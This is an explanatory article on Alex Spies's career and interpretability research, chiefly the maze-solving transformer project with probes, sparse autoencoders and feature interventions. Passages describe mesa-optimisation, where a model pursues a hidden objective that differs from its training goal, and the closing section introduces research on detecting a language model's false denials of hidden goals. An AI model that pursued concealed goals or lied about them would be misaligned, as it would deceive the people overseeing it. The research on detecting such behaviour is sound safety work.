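# Alex Spies: career and research on the inner workings of neural networks

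## Career from Imperial College London to FAR.AI

Alex F. Spies is a machine learning researcher who studies the inner workings of neural networks. He works at FAR.AI, a non-profit AI safety research organisation in Berkeley, California, where he researches deceptive behaviour in the most capable AI models and how to reduce it. His FAR.AI profile page lists him as a Member of Technical Staff in the heading and a Research Scientist in the text. These titles need not conflict, since many AI laboratories use the first for both researchers and engineers. Before joining FAR.AI, he earned a PhD at Imperial College London, held a research fellowship in Tokyo, and worked at the games company Epic Games. Nearly all his papers have several authors.

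### Basic concepts

Most of this research concerns the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which in a chatbot are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. In Spies's PhD research on mazes, one token usually stands for one square of the maze, so a five-by-five grid needs 25 coordinate tokens, and the model outputs its path one square at a time.

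While the network processes a sequence, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. At each token position, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, which had 512 entries in the maze models that Spies later studied. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it, and the next layer starts from the sum. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head gives every earlier position a weight and copies a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the current one. For example, a head might copy information about a noun to a later pronoun that refers to it.

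A network learns these computations during training, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the predictions are good. The finished network comes with no explanation of how it works, and mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find one. *Understanding Search and Goal Representations in Transformers*, the maze team's project proposal for 2024, describes it as "building and testing explanatory models" of a network's internal operations.

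A common tool for this is the probe, a small classifier trained to read a chosen fact from a model's activations. The simplest kind is the linear probe, which *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) defines as a logistic regression on the residual stream at a single layer and token. For an activation vector *h*, it computes σ(*w*·*h* + *b*). Training on labelled examples sets the weights *w* and the offset *b*, and σ converts *w*·*h* + *b* into a number between 0 and 1, which can be interpreted as the probability that the fact holds.

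A probe can find information that the network does not use. Some researchers would still call that information a "world model" if it mirrors the task, but *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition from Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner, under which the representation must preserve the structure of the environment and also affect what the model does. By that standard, a transformer has a world model of a maze if its activations record which squares connect and changing that record changes the model's path.

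### Doctoral research at Imperial

Spies did his PhD under Alessandra Russo and Murray Shanahan. FAR.AI lists the subject as "Interpretable Representations in Neural Networks". He was in Imperial's Department of Computing by July 2022. According to an undated copy of his GitHub profile, afspies, he had just finished the degree and was already working at Epic Games. Neither that profile nor FAR.AI's page dates the thesis.

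Before his work on transformers, Spies wrote *Sparse Relational Reasoning with Object-Centric Representations* (2022) with his two supervisors, Russo and Shanahan. They asked whether a network reasons better about relations between things, such as whether two rows of shapes follow the same pattern, when it receives a picture already divided into objects. They presented the work at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning in Baltimore.

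They compared two ways of encoding a picture. A convolutional network turns it into a grid of features that doesn't mark where one object ends and the next begins. Slot Attention turns it into "slots", vectors that are each meant to represent one object. They also built perfect slots from the known contents of each picture, to see how well slots could work if the encoder made no mistakes. They then fed the encodings into two modules designed for relational reasoning. RelationNet runs the same small network over every pair of feature vectors and adds up the outputs. PrediNet, which Shanahan had developed with other colleagues, uses attention to pick out two sets of features and computes simple linear relations between them.

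Dividing images into objects helped RelationNet but hurt PrediNet. On relational questions about simple coloured shapes, RelationNet scored 80% with the convolutional encoder, 90% with Slot Attention and 100% with perfect slots. The Relations Game tests whether a network can transfer what it learned from one kind of pattern to another. On one transfer, PrediNet scored 87% with the convolutional encoder and 73% with Slot Attention; on another, it scored 74% and 59%. Perfect slots raised the Slot Attention scores to 86% and 85%, which suggests that much of the problem was the Slot Attention encoder. It often missed objects, and a task that depends on all six objects in a picture cannot be solved if one is missing. Missed objects cannot be the whole explanation, because on a third transfer PrediNet did worse with perfect slots (58%) than with the convolutional encoder (66%). Another possible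 reason, according to the paper, is that a convolutional network can learn features that already describe relations, while Slot Attention encodes objects one at a time.

The other half of the study is closer to what Spies did next. He and his supervisors pushed PrediNet towards "sparse" relations, which depend on few objects or on few features of each object. To measure how simple the learned relations had become, they replaced the neural module with decision trees, which are branching series of threshold questions, and recorded how far the system's accuracy fell. A small fall meant that the trees were a fair description of the module's behaviour. Penalising large weights produced simpler relations and better transfer, while limiting the number of objects made little systematic difference. Even the simplified relations needed trees with many nodes, and the three researchers conceded that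 this limited how far a person could interpret them.

In the 2024 maze paper, Spies and colleagues again trained decision trees, this time to find which internal features of a transformer marked a particular connection in a maze.

By the spring of 2023 Spies had moved from object-based vision to transformers and AI safety. The documents do not show why. The closest he comes to a reason is a line on his GitHub profile, written after his PhD, about reverse-engineering networks "so we can try to stop them from thinking bad things". It states an aim for the work but does not explain how he came to it.

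### The maze project and who led it

The move came through AI Safety Camp, a research programme in which people with a project idea recruit a small team of applicants and work with them for a few months. At the eighth camp, which ran from March to June 2023, Spies joined a project proposed by Michael Ivanitskiy, then a second-year PhD student in applied mathematics at the Colorado School of Mines.

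Ivanitskiy had already tried a harder version of it. As an intern at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, he had worked under Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds on a fairly large transformer trained on human chess games. They wanted to find "search" inside it, meaning a process that considers possible future steps before choosing the next one. In his camp proposal, *Understanding Search in Transformers*, he wrote that this had been more ambitious than expected and that it was not even clear what finding search would mean. He turned to mazes as a more tractable problem. Their solutions are known, a computer can generate as many as needed, and solving one seems to require looking ahead.

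He also brought working code for generating the maze data and some rudimentary experiments on attention. He expected to spend 15 to 25 hours a week on the project because it was, in his words, "basically just my PhD research". On his project page, Ivanitskiy also describes the work as part of his thesis. His two doctoral advisers, Cecilia Diniz Behn and Samy Wu Fung, later became co-authors.

Ivanitskiy had offered to take up to four people, or more if someone else handled the organising. The team had nine members, including him, when it set out its plans in *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models*, posted on 7 May 2023 under the username tilker. The post lists Ivanitskiy as project lead, followed by Spies, who is given no title.

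His role then grew. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023) reported the first results, on how small transformers encode the layout of a maze. Spies was second of its twelve authors. The same twelve published *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2024) in the workshop proceedings, with Spies again second. The maze project recruited again for the 2024 camp, as one of 29 projects on offer. Its public listing named Ivanitskiy as project lead, with Tilman Räuker and Spies in parentheses after his name.

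The group released the follow-up paper on 16 December 2024, with the order of Spies and Ivanitskiy reversed. Spies was first and corresponding author, William Edwards was second, and Ivanitskiy was third. Russo and Shanahan, who were not authors on the first maze papers, joined this one.

FAR.AI says Spies "led research on two AI Safety Camp projects". The camp listing supports this for 2024, at least as shared leadership. For 2023, the claim is harder to reconcile with Ivanitskiy's proposal and the team's own post, which both list Ivanitskiy as the lead. FAR.AI may be using "led research" loosely for a senior role on the 2023 team, or it may be counting a different project. Ivanitskiy seems to have conceived the maze project and led its first round, while Spies seems to have joined as a team member, become a co-lead and then led the second paper.

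The other members' contributions are harder to identify, because an author list does not show who ran which experiment. Räuker had co-written a 2023 survey of methods for interpreting neural networks, so he brought broad knowledge of the techniques. Can Rager trained models in the 2023 round, studied how well they generalised, and traced how much individual components contributed to the output. Katsumi Inoue, a professor at Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII) in Tokyo, hosted Spies there and co-authored both the 2023 and the 2024 papers.

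### The Tokyo fellowship and the FAR Labs visit

Spies went to Tokyo on a fellowship from the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science (JSPS), the country's main funder of visiting researchers. FAR.AI calls it a "JSPS Doctoral Fellowship", while NII uses a different name in the title of *The research team of JSPS International Research Fellow SPIES Alex* (2024). The grant number in the acknowledgements of the 2024 maze paper, PE23026, suggests that it was a short-term JSPS postdoctoral fellowship. According to UArctic's call for applicants, *Invitation for collaborative research on public international law*, "PE" marks this type of fellowship, which lasts between one and twelve months and requires the fellow to be physically in Japan. The scheme is also open to people who have not finished a doctorate. JSPS's guidelines for the 2023 fiscal year, *Postdoctoral Fellowship for Research in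 Japan (Short-term)* (2022), invite "pre-/post-doctoral researchers" from the United States, Canada and Europe to work with a Japanese host.

The exact dates of the stay are not on record. Spies listed both Imperial and NII as affiliations on the maze paper of December 2023, and NII still called him a JSPS fellow when it announced a prize that he and his colleagues had won on 6 April 2024. Part of the fellowship therefore probably fell in the winter of 2023–24, in the middle of his doctorate and the maze project.

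*Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, by Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, presented the team's first results. It shared the Best Poster Award with another entry at Technical AI Safety 2024, a conference in Tokyo where only seven people presented posters.

According to the 2024 paper, Spies had support from a project of the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, as well as from JSPS. The authors also thank the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on risks from advanced AI, and FAR Labs, FAR.AI's shared office for safety researchers, for hosting three of them on a residency visit. They thank members of FAR's technical staff for advice. The maze group thus had a working connection with FAR.AI before Spies took a job there. The acknowledgements do not name the three visitors, and it is unknown whether Spies was one of them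 or whether the visit had anything to do with his later move.

### Epic Games, Pivotal and FAR.AI

The evidence for Spies's time at Epic Games is thinner than for any other step in his career. It comes from a stored copy of his GitHub profile, which he wrote himself. In the heading, he describes himself as a research engineer at the company, working on AI agents built from language models to help people create content for its platforms. Further down, he lists himself as a research-engineering intern there, adapting language models for creative tools. The internship may have led to the job, with the older line left in place, but the profile gives no dates for either post. He wrote that he was also doing research on technical alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. The same page links to the maze team's software and to a tutorial on attention that he had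 written for Imperial's deep learning course.

Spies has also been a technical advisor to the Pivotal Fellowship, according to FAR.AI, which does not give dates for the role. Pivotal Research's *Inside Pivotal* describes the fellowship as a nine-week, fully funded programme in London for people entering AI safety research, with technical and governance tracks. Räuker, Spies's colleague from the maze project, is its co-director.

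Spies's start date at FAR.AI is not public either. He was there by October 2026, when he, Oskar Hollinsworth and three others released a paper on using probes to detect lies in large language models. All five listed FAR.AI as their affiliation, and Spies shared equal credit with Hollinsworth, the first author. FAR.AI's profile of Spies lists his interests as applied interpretability and scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check.

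## Reading a maze from a transformer's internal state

The maze project grew out of a worry that a network could score well in training by running its own optimisation process. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) named this mesa-optimisation in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. That objective could differ from the training objective and still produce the same behaviour during training.

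Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The agent is rewarded for reaching a door, but it would earn just as much if it had learned to reach red things. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent seeking red things might navigate competently to the wrong place. Nobody could tell from its behaviour during training which goal it had learned. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by its internal structure, not its behaviour, so finding out whether a system is one requires a way to look inside it.

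### Why the team chose mazes

In *Searching for Search* (2022), NicholasKees and janus, two Conjecture researchers writing under their usernames, suggested training transformers on tasks that seem to need search, such as chess or mazes, and then looking for the search mechanism. They also gave reasons why a transformer might not learn one. It has a fixed number of layers and cannot send information back to an earlier layer, which limits how many steps of reasoning it can do before producing each token. It might instead rely on a large collection of heuristics, or learned shortcuts.

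Ivanitskiy had commented on a draft of that post, and he explained in his camp proposal, *Understanding Search in Transformers*, why mazes were a good test. The model may have to choose between two plausible routes at the first step. He argued that if it reliably picks the right one, it must in some sense have already solved the whole maze.

The team was more cautious in its May 2023 post, *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models*. A model might do well by memorising solutions to patterns that recur across mazes, which would be a heuristic rather than search. Some of the team's hypotheses fell between heuristics and search, and the team warned that a sophisticated search algorithm might be hard to distinguish from crude heuristics that were good enough for mazes.

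It described three possible outcomes:

- The model memorises every maze and does badly on new ones. The team thought this was the least interesting result and expected to avoid it by adjusting the training settings.
- The model learns heuristics but does not search. It might still build an internal map of the maze.
- The model learns to search. If the team could explain how, the result might help people control more powerful models.

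The team thought it "fairly plausible" that the models would not learn any systematic search. If the models did learn one, the team expected them to search over larger chunks of the maze rather than square by square.

On their Tokyo poster, Ivanitskiy and colleagues also gave three practical reasons for using mazes: small models are easier to analyse, people can easily see the spatial structure, and solving a maze is a good test of whether a model can plan. In its 2024 proposal, *Understanding Search and Goal Representations in Transformers*, the team added that mazes allow explicit or implied goals and are easier to score than chess. Researchers can also change the mazes after training to see what a model has learned. In a comment under the May post, Can Rager imagined a network that had learned to go to the top right corner because the target was always there during training.

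Rubi Hudson's *Searching for Searching for Search* (2024) criticized the whole research direction as "conceptually fraught", perhaps to the point of not being worth pursuing. There is also some evidence that small transformers are poor at learning to search. Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, found that they had more difficulty with larger graphs, and that adding parameters did not fix this.

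### Turning a maze into text

The transformer never receives a picture of the maze. It receives a list of connections between squares, then a start and a target, and it has to continue with the path. Take a two-by-two maze with one internal wall, between the top left square (0,0) and the bottom left square (1,0). The first number is the row and the second is the column. The training text for this maze would have four parts, each between a pair of marker tokens:

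| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Connections | (1,1) ↔ (0,1) ; (1,0) ↔ (1,1) ; (0,0) ↔ (0,1) ; |
| Start | (0,0) |
| Target | (1,0) |
| Path | (0,0) (0,1) (1,1) (1,0) |

No token represents the wall, so the model has to infer it from the missing connection between (0,0) and (1,0). The connections come in random order, and each coordinate is a single arbitrary symbol, so the model also has to learn that (0,0) and (0,1) are neighbours. In a test, the model receives everything up to the marker that opens the path, then repeatedly adds its most probable next token until it outputs the marker that closes the path.

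The text gets long quickly. A six-by-six maze with no loops and no unreachable squares has 35 connections. Each takes four tokens (two coordinates, a connector and a semicolon), for a total of 140 tokens, not counting the start and target.

The team wrote its own software, maze-dataset, to produce these texts. *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets* (Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a tool for studying how models respond when test data differ from training data. Spies was third of the eleven authors. The library can generate mazes in several ways. Randomised depth-first search carves a passage from square to square, backing up whenever it gets stuck, and by default leaves exactly one route between any two squares. Percolation opens each possible connection at random, which can create loops. The library finds the shortest path with A*, a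 standard search algorithm, and can output the same maze as text or as an image.

The team kept developing the library after the first maze papers. In October 2025, Ivanitskiy, Sandoval and colleagues published an expanded version in the *Journal of Open Source Software* as *maze-dataset*, with Spies again third author. The library has 19 settings for converting a maze to text, which combine into more than 5.8 million formats. Other groups have used it to compare training methods for multi-step planning and to build a benchmark from videos of mazes. By May 2026, PyPI, the main public index of Python software, offered version 1.4.2.

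### How well the models solved mazes

In the December 2023 study, Ivanitskiy and colleagues concentrated on two transformers that they called "hallway" and "jirpy". Hallway has about 1.2 million parameters, six layers and a residual stream of 128 numbers. The team trained it only on "forkless" mazes, where following the corridor is nearly enough. Jirpy has about 9.6 million parameters, twelve layers and a residual stream of 256 numbers, and it trained on mazes with forks. (An appendix table in the paper swaps the two parameter counts. The main text and the Tokyo poster agree on the figures given here, and they fit the sizes of the networks.)

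The team tested both models on new mazes made by depth-first search, which have forks and therefore differ from anything in hallway's training:

| Result | hallway, 6×6 | jirpy, 6×6 | hallway, 7×7 | jirpy, 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the right path | 24.2% | 82.4% | 36.7% | 29.3% |
| No walls crossed | 37.5% | 84.0% | 41.4% | 29.7% |
| Reached the target | 94.5% | 99.2% | 76.6% | 98.4% |

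Jirpy almost always reached the target, but often by going through walls. On the seven-by-seven mazes, at least 68% of its paths reached the target but included an illegal step. Nothing in the set-up prevents such steps. In their May post, the researchers compared this lack of enforcement to the way language models learn grammar from examples without anyone enforcing it.

The drop from 82.4% to 29.3% is large for one extra row and column. The researchers had expected a model that searched to cope better with unfamiliar mazes than one that relied on heuristics, so the drop is some evidence that jirpy didn't search. But jirpy had trained on mazes whose dense part was at most six by six, and a full seven-by-seven maze needs 192 tokens for its connections instead of 140. It may have struggled with the longer text rather than the maze itself. On the Tokyo poster, the team reported that newer models,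 which encoded tokens' relative positions, generalised much better to both larger and smaller mazes.

The first move out of the starting square, the one Ivanitskiy's argument was about, was also the hardest for jirpy. It got this move right in 86.7% of six-by-six mazes, compared with 99.2% for a random later step before the target. In seven-by-seven mazes, it got the first move right 60.2% of the time. Some starting squares have only one exit, so these figures overstate how often jirpy chose correctly when there was more than one.

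### Decoding the walls

To find out whether jirpy had an internal map, the researchers trained linear probes on its residual stream. They followed the method of Neel Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has a Linear Emergent World Model* (2023), which studied a transformer trained on the board game Othello.

They read the activations at a single token, the marker that opens the path. It comes after the whole description of the maze, so information about every connection can reach it. Each square then gets four probes, one for each direction in which there might be a wall. A six-by-six grid therefore needs 6 × 6 × 4 = 144 probes at each layer, all reading the same 256 numbers. A probe predicts a wall when its weighted sum of these numbers is above 0.5:

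*R*(*t*) · *p*(*x*, *y*, direction) > 0.5

Here *R*(*t*) is the residual stream at the marker and *p* is the probe's list of weights. Together, the 144 answers make a map of the maze.

The probes worked best at layer 2, early in the network, and became less accurate in later layers. Among the team's other good models with a readable map, probe accuracy peaked at layer 2 in four-fifths and at layer 3 in the rest, at above 90%. A second method, the Tuned Lens, supported the early timing. It translates a middle layer's activations into a guess at the next token, and it showed that after layer 2 jirpy gave relatively more probability to neighbouring squares with an open connection.

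Probes could score 65% without any information about the particular maze. The outer boundary always has walls, so 24 of the 144 probes can be right every time by always predicting a wall. In a fully connected six-by-six maze without loops, 35 of the 60 possible internal connections are open. Two probes cover each connection, so the other 120 probes would be right 70 times if they always predicted "no wall", for a total of 94 correct answers out of 144. An accuracy above 90% is still strong evidence of a map, but the weaker models, whose probes never passed 80%, are less impressive against this baseline.

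The probes could read a map of the maze in the very best models, but not in every model that solved mazes. The others may have solved them without a map, or stored one in a form the probes could not detect. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026) describes a transformer trained on Sudoku that organised information about the board by rows, columns and boxes rather than cell by cell. Probes that assume the layout a human would use can miss a structure like that.

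Ivanitskiy and colleagues also trained probes on saved copies of the models from different points in training. Jirpy's map improved fastest when its maze-solving improved most sharply, which resembles "grokking", where a network suddenly becomes much better at examples it has not seen. The researchers called the timing "suggestive but incomplete evidence" that jirpy used its map. Hallway never formed a clear map. This would make sense if a model needs a map to solve forks but not to follow corridors, but the two models also differ in size and training, so the cause is unclear from this comparison.

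### Adjacency heads

Hallway could still follow a corridor, and the team looked for the attention heads responsible. They measured how much each head's output pushed the model towards the correct next token, relative to the average of all the others, and used this to pick out several heads to examine. When hallway was partway along a path, one head in the last layer attended mostly to squares one legal step away, not to squares on the other side of a wall. The team called it an adjacency head.

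In May the researchers had predicted that some heads would attend to neighbouring squares on the grid regardless of walls. They expected that taking walls into account would need at least two layers, one to find the current square in the list of connections and another to look up what it connects to. A lookup like this would explain how hallway follows corridors without a map of the whole maze. After training, the vectors for the coordinate tokens of nearby squares were more alike than those of distant squares, whether or not a wall stood between them. This may be part of why the models jump through walls.

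The adjacency head and the decoded map come from different models, so the study does not show that a head uses the map. The team also did not switch the head off to see whether hallway began to fail. Ivanitskiy and colleagues called the evidence for these heads preliminary in the shorter version for a workshop at NeurIPS 2023, a major machine learning conference.

The map has the same weakness, since jirpy may not have used what the probes found. *Searching for Search*, by NicholasKees and janus, had given the example of a probe for "king safety" in a chess program that might actually be detecting the number of pieces on the board. In the Othello work, researchers had changed the model's moves by editing its internal board. The maze study included no such experiment, and Spies and colleagues later wrote that it had been difficult in the earlier work to intervene on the features found by linear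 probes. Even if jirpy did use the map, that would not prove that it searched, since the team had said from the start that a model relying on heuristics might also have one.

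## Changing the internal maze to test whether the model uses it

On their Tokyo poster, Ivanitskiy and colleagues listed as open questions whether the structures they had found played a causal role and whether the team could redirect a model towards a different goal. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) treats the first question as a problem for probes in general.

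*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, a 2024 paper led by Spies, examined whether the model uses its internal maze. Spies and colleagues revised the paper in March 2025. Its header labels it a conference paper at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, but they presented it as a poster at an ICLR workshop on world models.

### Stan and Terry

The study focuses on two transformers, Stan and Terry, which encode the order of tokens differently. Stan reached 96.6% accuracy on mazes and Terry 94.3%.

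A transformer needs some code for position, because attention alone would treat its input as an unordered collection. Stan uses learned position codes, which are vectors learned in training, one for each position, that the model adds to the tokens there. Terry uses rotary position codes. Before an attention head compares two tokens, it rotates their vectors by angles proportional to their positions, *m* and *n*. Position then affects the comparison only through the distance *m* − *n*, so being three tokens back has the same effect anywhere in the text.

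This matters when a maze has more connections than any in training, because its text then extends to positions for which Stan never learned a useful vector. Of the transformers the team trained, only those with rotary codes could solve any of these mazes.

### How the models record a connection

In a connection such as `(1,2) ↔ (1,3) ;`, the two coordinates are one and three tokens before the semicolon. Spies and colleagues found first-layer attention heads that attend from each semicolon to these two positions and copy the information there. Three of Stan's eight first-layer heads do this, as do all four of Terry's. After the first layer, the residual stream at the semicolon contains information about both ends of the connection.

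One of Stan's three heads attends to squares whose row and column numbers add up to an even number, and the other two attend to those with an odd sum. Even and odd squares alternate like the colours of a chessboard, so every connection joins one of each. For the connection above, the "even" head attends to (1,3) and the "odd" heads attend to (1,2). Terry's heads follow a less regular pattern.

The attention patterns show where the information comes from but not how the model stores it. For that, the team used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few active "features" from a much larger set. Its encoder turns an activation vector *x* into feature values *z*, most of which are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds an approximation of *x*:

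*x̂* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*

Each *d* is a fixed direction in the residual stream, and *b* is a constant offset. The autoencoder learns its features without labels. Training penalises the difference between *x* and *x̂*, and it also penalises feature activity, which keeps most features at zero.

The autoencoders for Stan and Terry had 2,048 features for the 512 numbers in the residual stream. On average, about 28 features were active at once in Stan and 21 in Terry. To check that the reconstruction had kept the information the models used, the team replaced the real activations with it. The average error in predicting tokens stayed the same, at 6.35 for Stan and 8.18 for Terry. Replacing the activations with zeros raised the error to 8.61 and 8.52. The check is stronger evidence for Stan than for Terry, because zeroing the activations barely raised Terry's error.

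Next, the team identified which of the 2,048 features represented each connection. For each possible connection, they trained a decision tree to predict whether it was present from the feature values at a semicolon. In Terry, one feature was almost enough. In Stan, the trees used two features, one specific to the connection and one, number 1422, that appeared for every connection. A second autoencoder trained on Stan produced the same two-part code, so it was probably not an accident of one training run. Most features in both models were more spread out and harder to interpret than these.

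The attention heads and the autoencoder features gave two independent descriptions of the same record, and the team checked whether they agreed. For Stan, they calculated what the three heads should write at a semicolon, given the two coordinates. They then compared its direction with a combination of the two features:

specific feature − 0.6 × general feature

The directions were similar, although the team had picked the factor of 0.6 to make them match as closely as possible. The team also replaced the outputs of individual heads and watched which features changed. In Stan, the results supported the same account. Terry's heads are less well understood, although its features are simpler. Replacing its heads clearly changed the features, but the team could not see a clear pattern in the changes.

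Stan's two-part code may explain why the team had struggled to change the earlier models' behaviour with linear probes. A probe gives one direction for each connection, and editing the activations along that direction could disturb the general feature or miss part of the code. More generally, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) explain in *Steering LLMs?* that the weights that best detect a feature need not match the direction in which the network represents it, so they use the decoder's directions to edit a model. Spies and colleagues concluded that, in at least some cases, probing would not have been enough to find a causal world model. They linked the difference between Stan's and Terry's codes to the position codes, but the two models also have different numbers of heads, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

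### Adding and removing connections

In Terry, feature 250 represents the connection between (1,2) and (1,3). In one of the paper's examples, the maze had a wall between these squares, and Terry found the correct path around it. The team then switched on feature 250 after the first layer without changing the text of the maze. Terry's new path went through the wall, along the route that would have been correct if the squares had been connected.

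The team repeated this kind of test with 200 examples for each connection, using only mazes the model had already solved correctly. An intervention counted as a success if the model behaved as the altered maze required. To add a connection, they had to switch its feature on at semicolons that belonged to other connections, since the missing one had no semicolon. They set the feature to the value it would have had if the connection had been in the text. A fixed value of 10 mostly worked less well. In Terry, the feature for one typical connection never rose above about 4.7, so 10 may have been too high.

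To remove a connection, the team started with a maze that contained it and set the connection's feature to zero. This changed the path less reliably than adding a connection did. Spies and colleagues suggested that the model relies more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent.

Only the results from Terry support the asymmetry. In Stan, adding a connection worked in 35% of cases and removing one never worked, but Stan could not solve the mazes used in the removal tests even before the intervention, so there was no correct behaviour to change. These mazes start with one connection too many, which makes their text longer than anything in Stan's training.

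Stan failed when the extra connection came as text. Its 35% shows that it could sometimes use the connection when the team added it as a feature, which kept the text the same length. At least part of Stan's method for finding a path therefore works on more connections than its training mazes contained, and the position codes prevent it from reading longer mazes.

The asymmetry in Terry has other possible explanations. Adding a connection was a stronger intervention than removing one, because it changed many semicolons, while removal changed only the semicolon where the feature was active. Some of the harder-to-interpret features might also carry information about a connection, which would remain when its main feature was set to zero.

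Other researchers have also found that switching off a feature has little effect. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to make two small language models forget dangerous biology. Setting the relevant features to zero was ineffective, so they had to use negative values. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar result for an image classifier, where suppressing one feature across a whole picture lowered the correct class's score by only 0.098 on average. These results make the weak effect of removing features in Terry less surprising, but they don't show that adding features works better in general.

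### Whether features can steer larger models

Spies and colleagues wrote that AI safety researchers need to know how reliably autoencoder features can be found and used, because some hope to monitor or constrain models with them. Mazes are a favourable case because the possible connections form a short, exact list and a computer can check every path, while concepts in a language model are much vaguer.

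The best-known negative result is in *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which compared ways of making two Gemma language models include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in their answers. Another language model rated the answers for fluency, relevance and use of the concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by finetuning (further training). Sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler method, which subtracts the average activations without the concept from the average with it.

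Part of the problem may be how researchers choose the features. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov separated features that respond to a concept in the input from features that push the concept into the output. Features that scored high on output steered well, while those that scored high on input did not, even when they looked relevant. The maze study used decision trees to select features by what they responded to, which did not guarantee that the features would affect the path, so changing them was a real test.

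Jørgensen and Hansen also chose features using labelled data, and they tuned each one's strength separately. On the same benchmark, their features performed nearly as well as LoRA, a form of finetuning that needs little compute, but worse than prompting. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, which is hard to reconcile with Arad and colleagues' explanation. They describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and think it is more useful for research than for products. The maze study also used steering for research, to find out what a feature does.

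Qin, Cohen and Reddy's *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) offers the closest support from large language models for the idea that models store connections and use them, though it doesn't involve autoencoders. They gave models facts such as "Alice has daughter Beth" and "Beth has daughter Carol", then asked how Alice and Carol were related. They found that the models stored mainly the separate links and combined them when a question required it. When they altered the stored information, the answers changed as they had predicted. These separate links resemble Terry's one feature per connection, but in models with billions of parameters.

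### Did the maze models search?

Spies and colleagues showed that Terry, and to a lesser extent Stan, uses its internal record of the maze. That record is a world model by the definition they adopted. They did not show that either model searches for a path, because switching on feature 250 changes the record, and any method that uses the record, whether search or a learned shortcut, would then produce a different path. They explained how the first layer builds the record, but not how later layers turn it into a path.

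Kniazev and Fijalkow did explain that last stage for the Sudoku transformer, and it involves no search. Certain neurons in the last layer each detect when only one digit is still possible for a particular cell, then promote that digit. *Spectral Journey* (2025) describes transformers that find shortest paths using distances between learned vectors for the connections, rather than by exploring the graph step by step.

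*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) came much closer to finding search. A six-layer transformer received the branches of a tree as text and had to output the path from the root to a chosen leaf. It succeeded on 99.7% of new trees. The first step usually depends on where the leaf is, so the model needs to work out the route before it starts.

They found that it works backwards from the goal:

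1. The first layer stores each node's parent alongside the node, and copies the goal to the last token of the input.
2. Each later layer looks up the parent of the node it has reached and moves one step up the tree. Six layers can climb five steps in this way.
3. For longer paths, the model also climbs from several other nodes at the same time and stores the results at tokens that it doesn't need for anything else. The last layers join these pieces together.

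To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues inserted an attention head's output on one tree into a run on another. If both trees had the same node at the relevant distance above the goal, the swap should make no difference. This mostly held for the first four layers. In the last two, it held only when the goal was fewer than five steps away, which led them to look for the extra mechanism described in step 3.

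This is good evidence that a transformer can work out several future steps before it outputs the first one. Whether this counts as search depends on how much choice search has to involve. Every node in a tree has only one parent, so the model never has to choose between routes on its way up. A maze is harder because its connections have no direction and several of a square's neighbours might lead back to the start. The method that Brinkmann and colleagues found would not work in Stan or Terry without some way of handling these choices. A similar test on the maze models would check whether their activations represent squares further along the route before they output the first step.

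Small transformers can also learn a broader kind of search, on graphs in which a node can have several parents. Saparov trained them on examples designed so that shortcuts would not work. For every node, the models tracked which other nodes could be reached from it. Each layer merged these sets, so the distance covered could double with each layer. A model trained to search up to 12 steps ahead could also search 13 and 14 steps ahead, but no further. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives a mathematical construction with the same doubling, so a network with as few layers as a maze model could in principle search far ahead.

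What a model learns also depends on its training data. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) compared a model trained on random walks through small grids with others trained on shortest paths. The random-walk model built an internal map, and from layer 8 onwards it no longer needed the record of its past moves. The shortest-path models kept depending on that record and never formed a comparable map. Stan and Terry also trained on solved paths, but they did form a map. One likely reason is that their text lists every connection, while the models in the grid study had to work out the layout from a walk.

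More recent evidence on search is mixed and mostly indirect. *TACIT* (2026) describes a transformer that turns a picture of a maze into a picture of its solution. In all 20 mazes examined, the start, middle and end of the path appeared at the same moment, which the paper interprets as evidence against step-by-step search. But a network could explore the maze internally before drawing the whole path at once. In *Position*, Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025) looked inside two Llama language models as they checked a route through a small set of rooms. The order in which pairs of rooms became prominent from layer to layer matched neither of two standard search algorithms, with average overlaps of 18% and 24%. That comparison assumes that each layer performs one step, so a model that searched from every room in parallel, as Saparov's did, could also fail to match them.

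## Detecting lies in large language models

Researchers can check a model's internal record of a maze against the real walls. They have no such check when a large language model denies having a hidden goal, and the model may use the same words whether the denial is true or false. *Telling FIBS*, the October 2026 paper by Hollinsworth, Spies, Tigist Diriba, Adam Gleave and Chris Cundy, examines whether probes can distinguish true denials from false ones.

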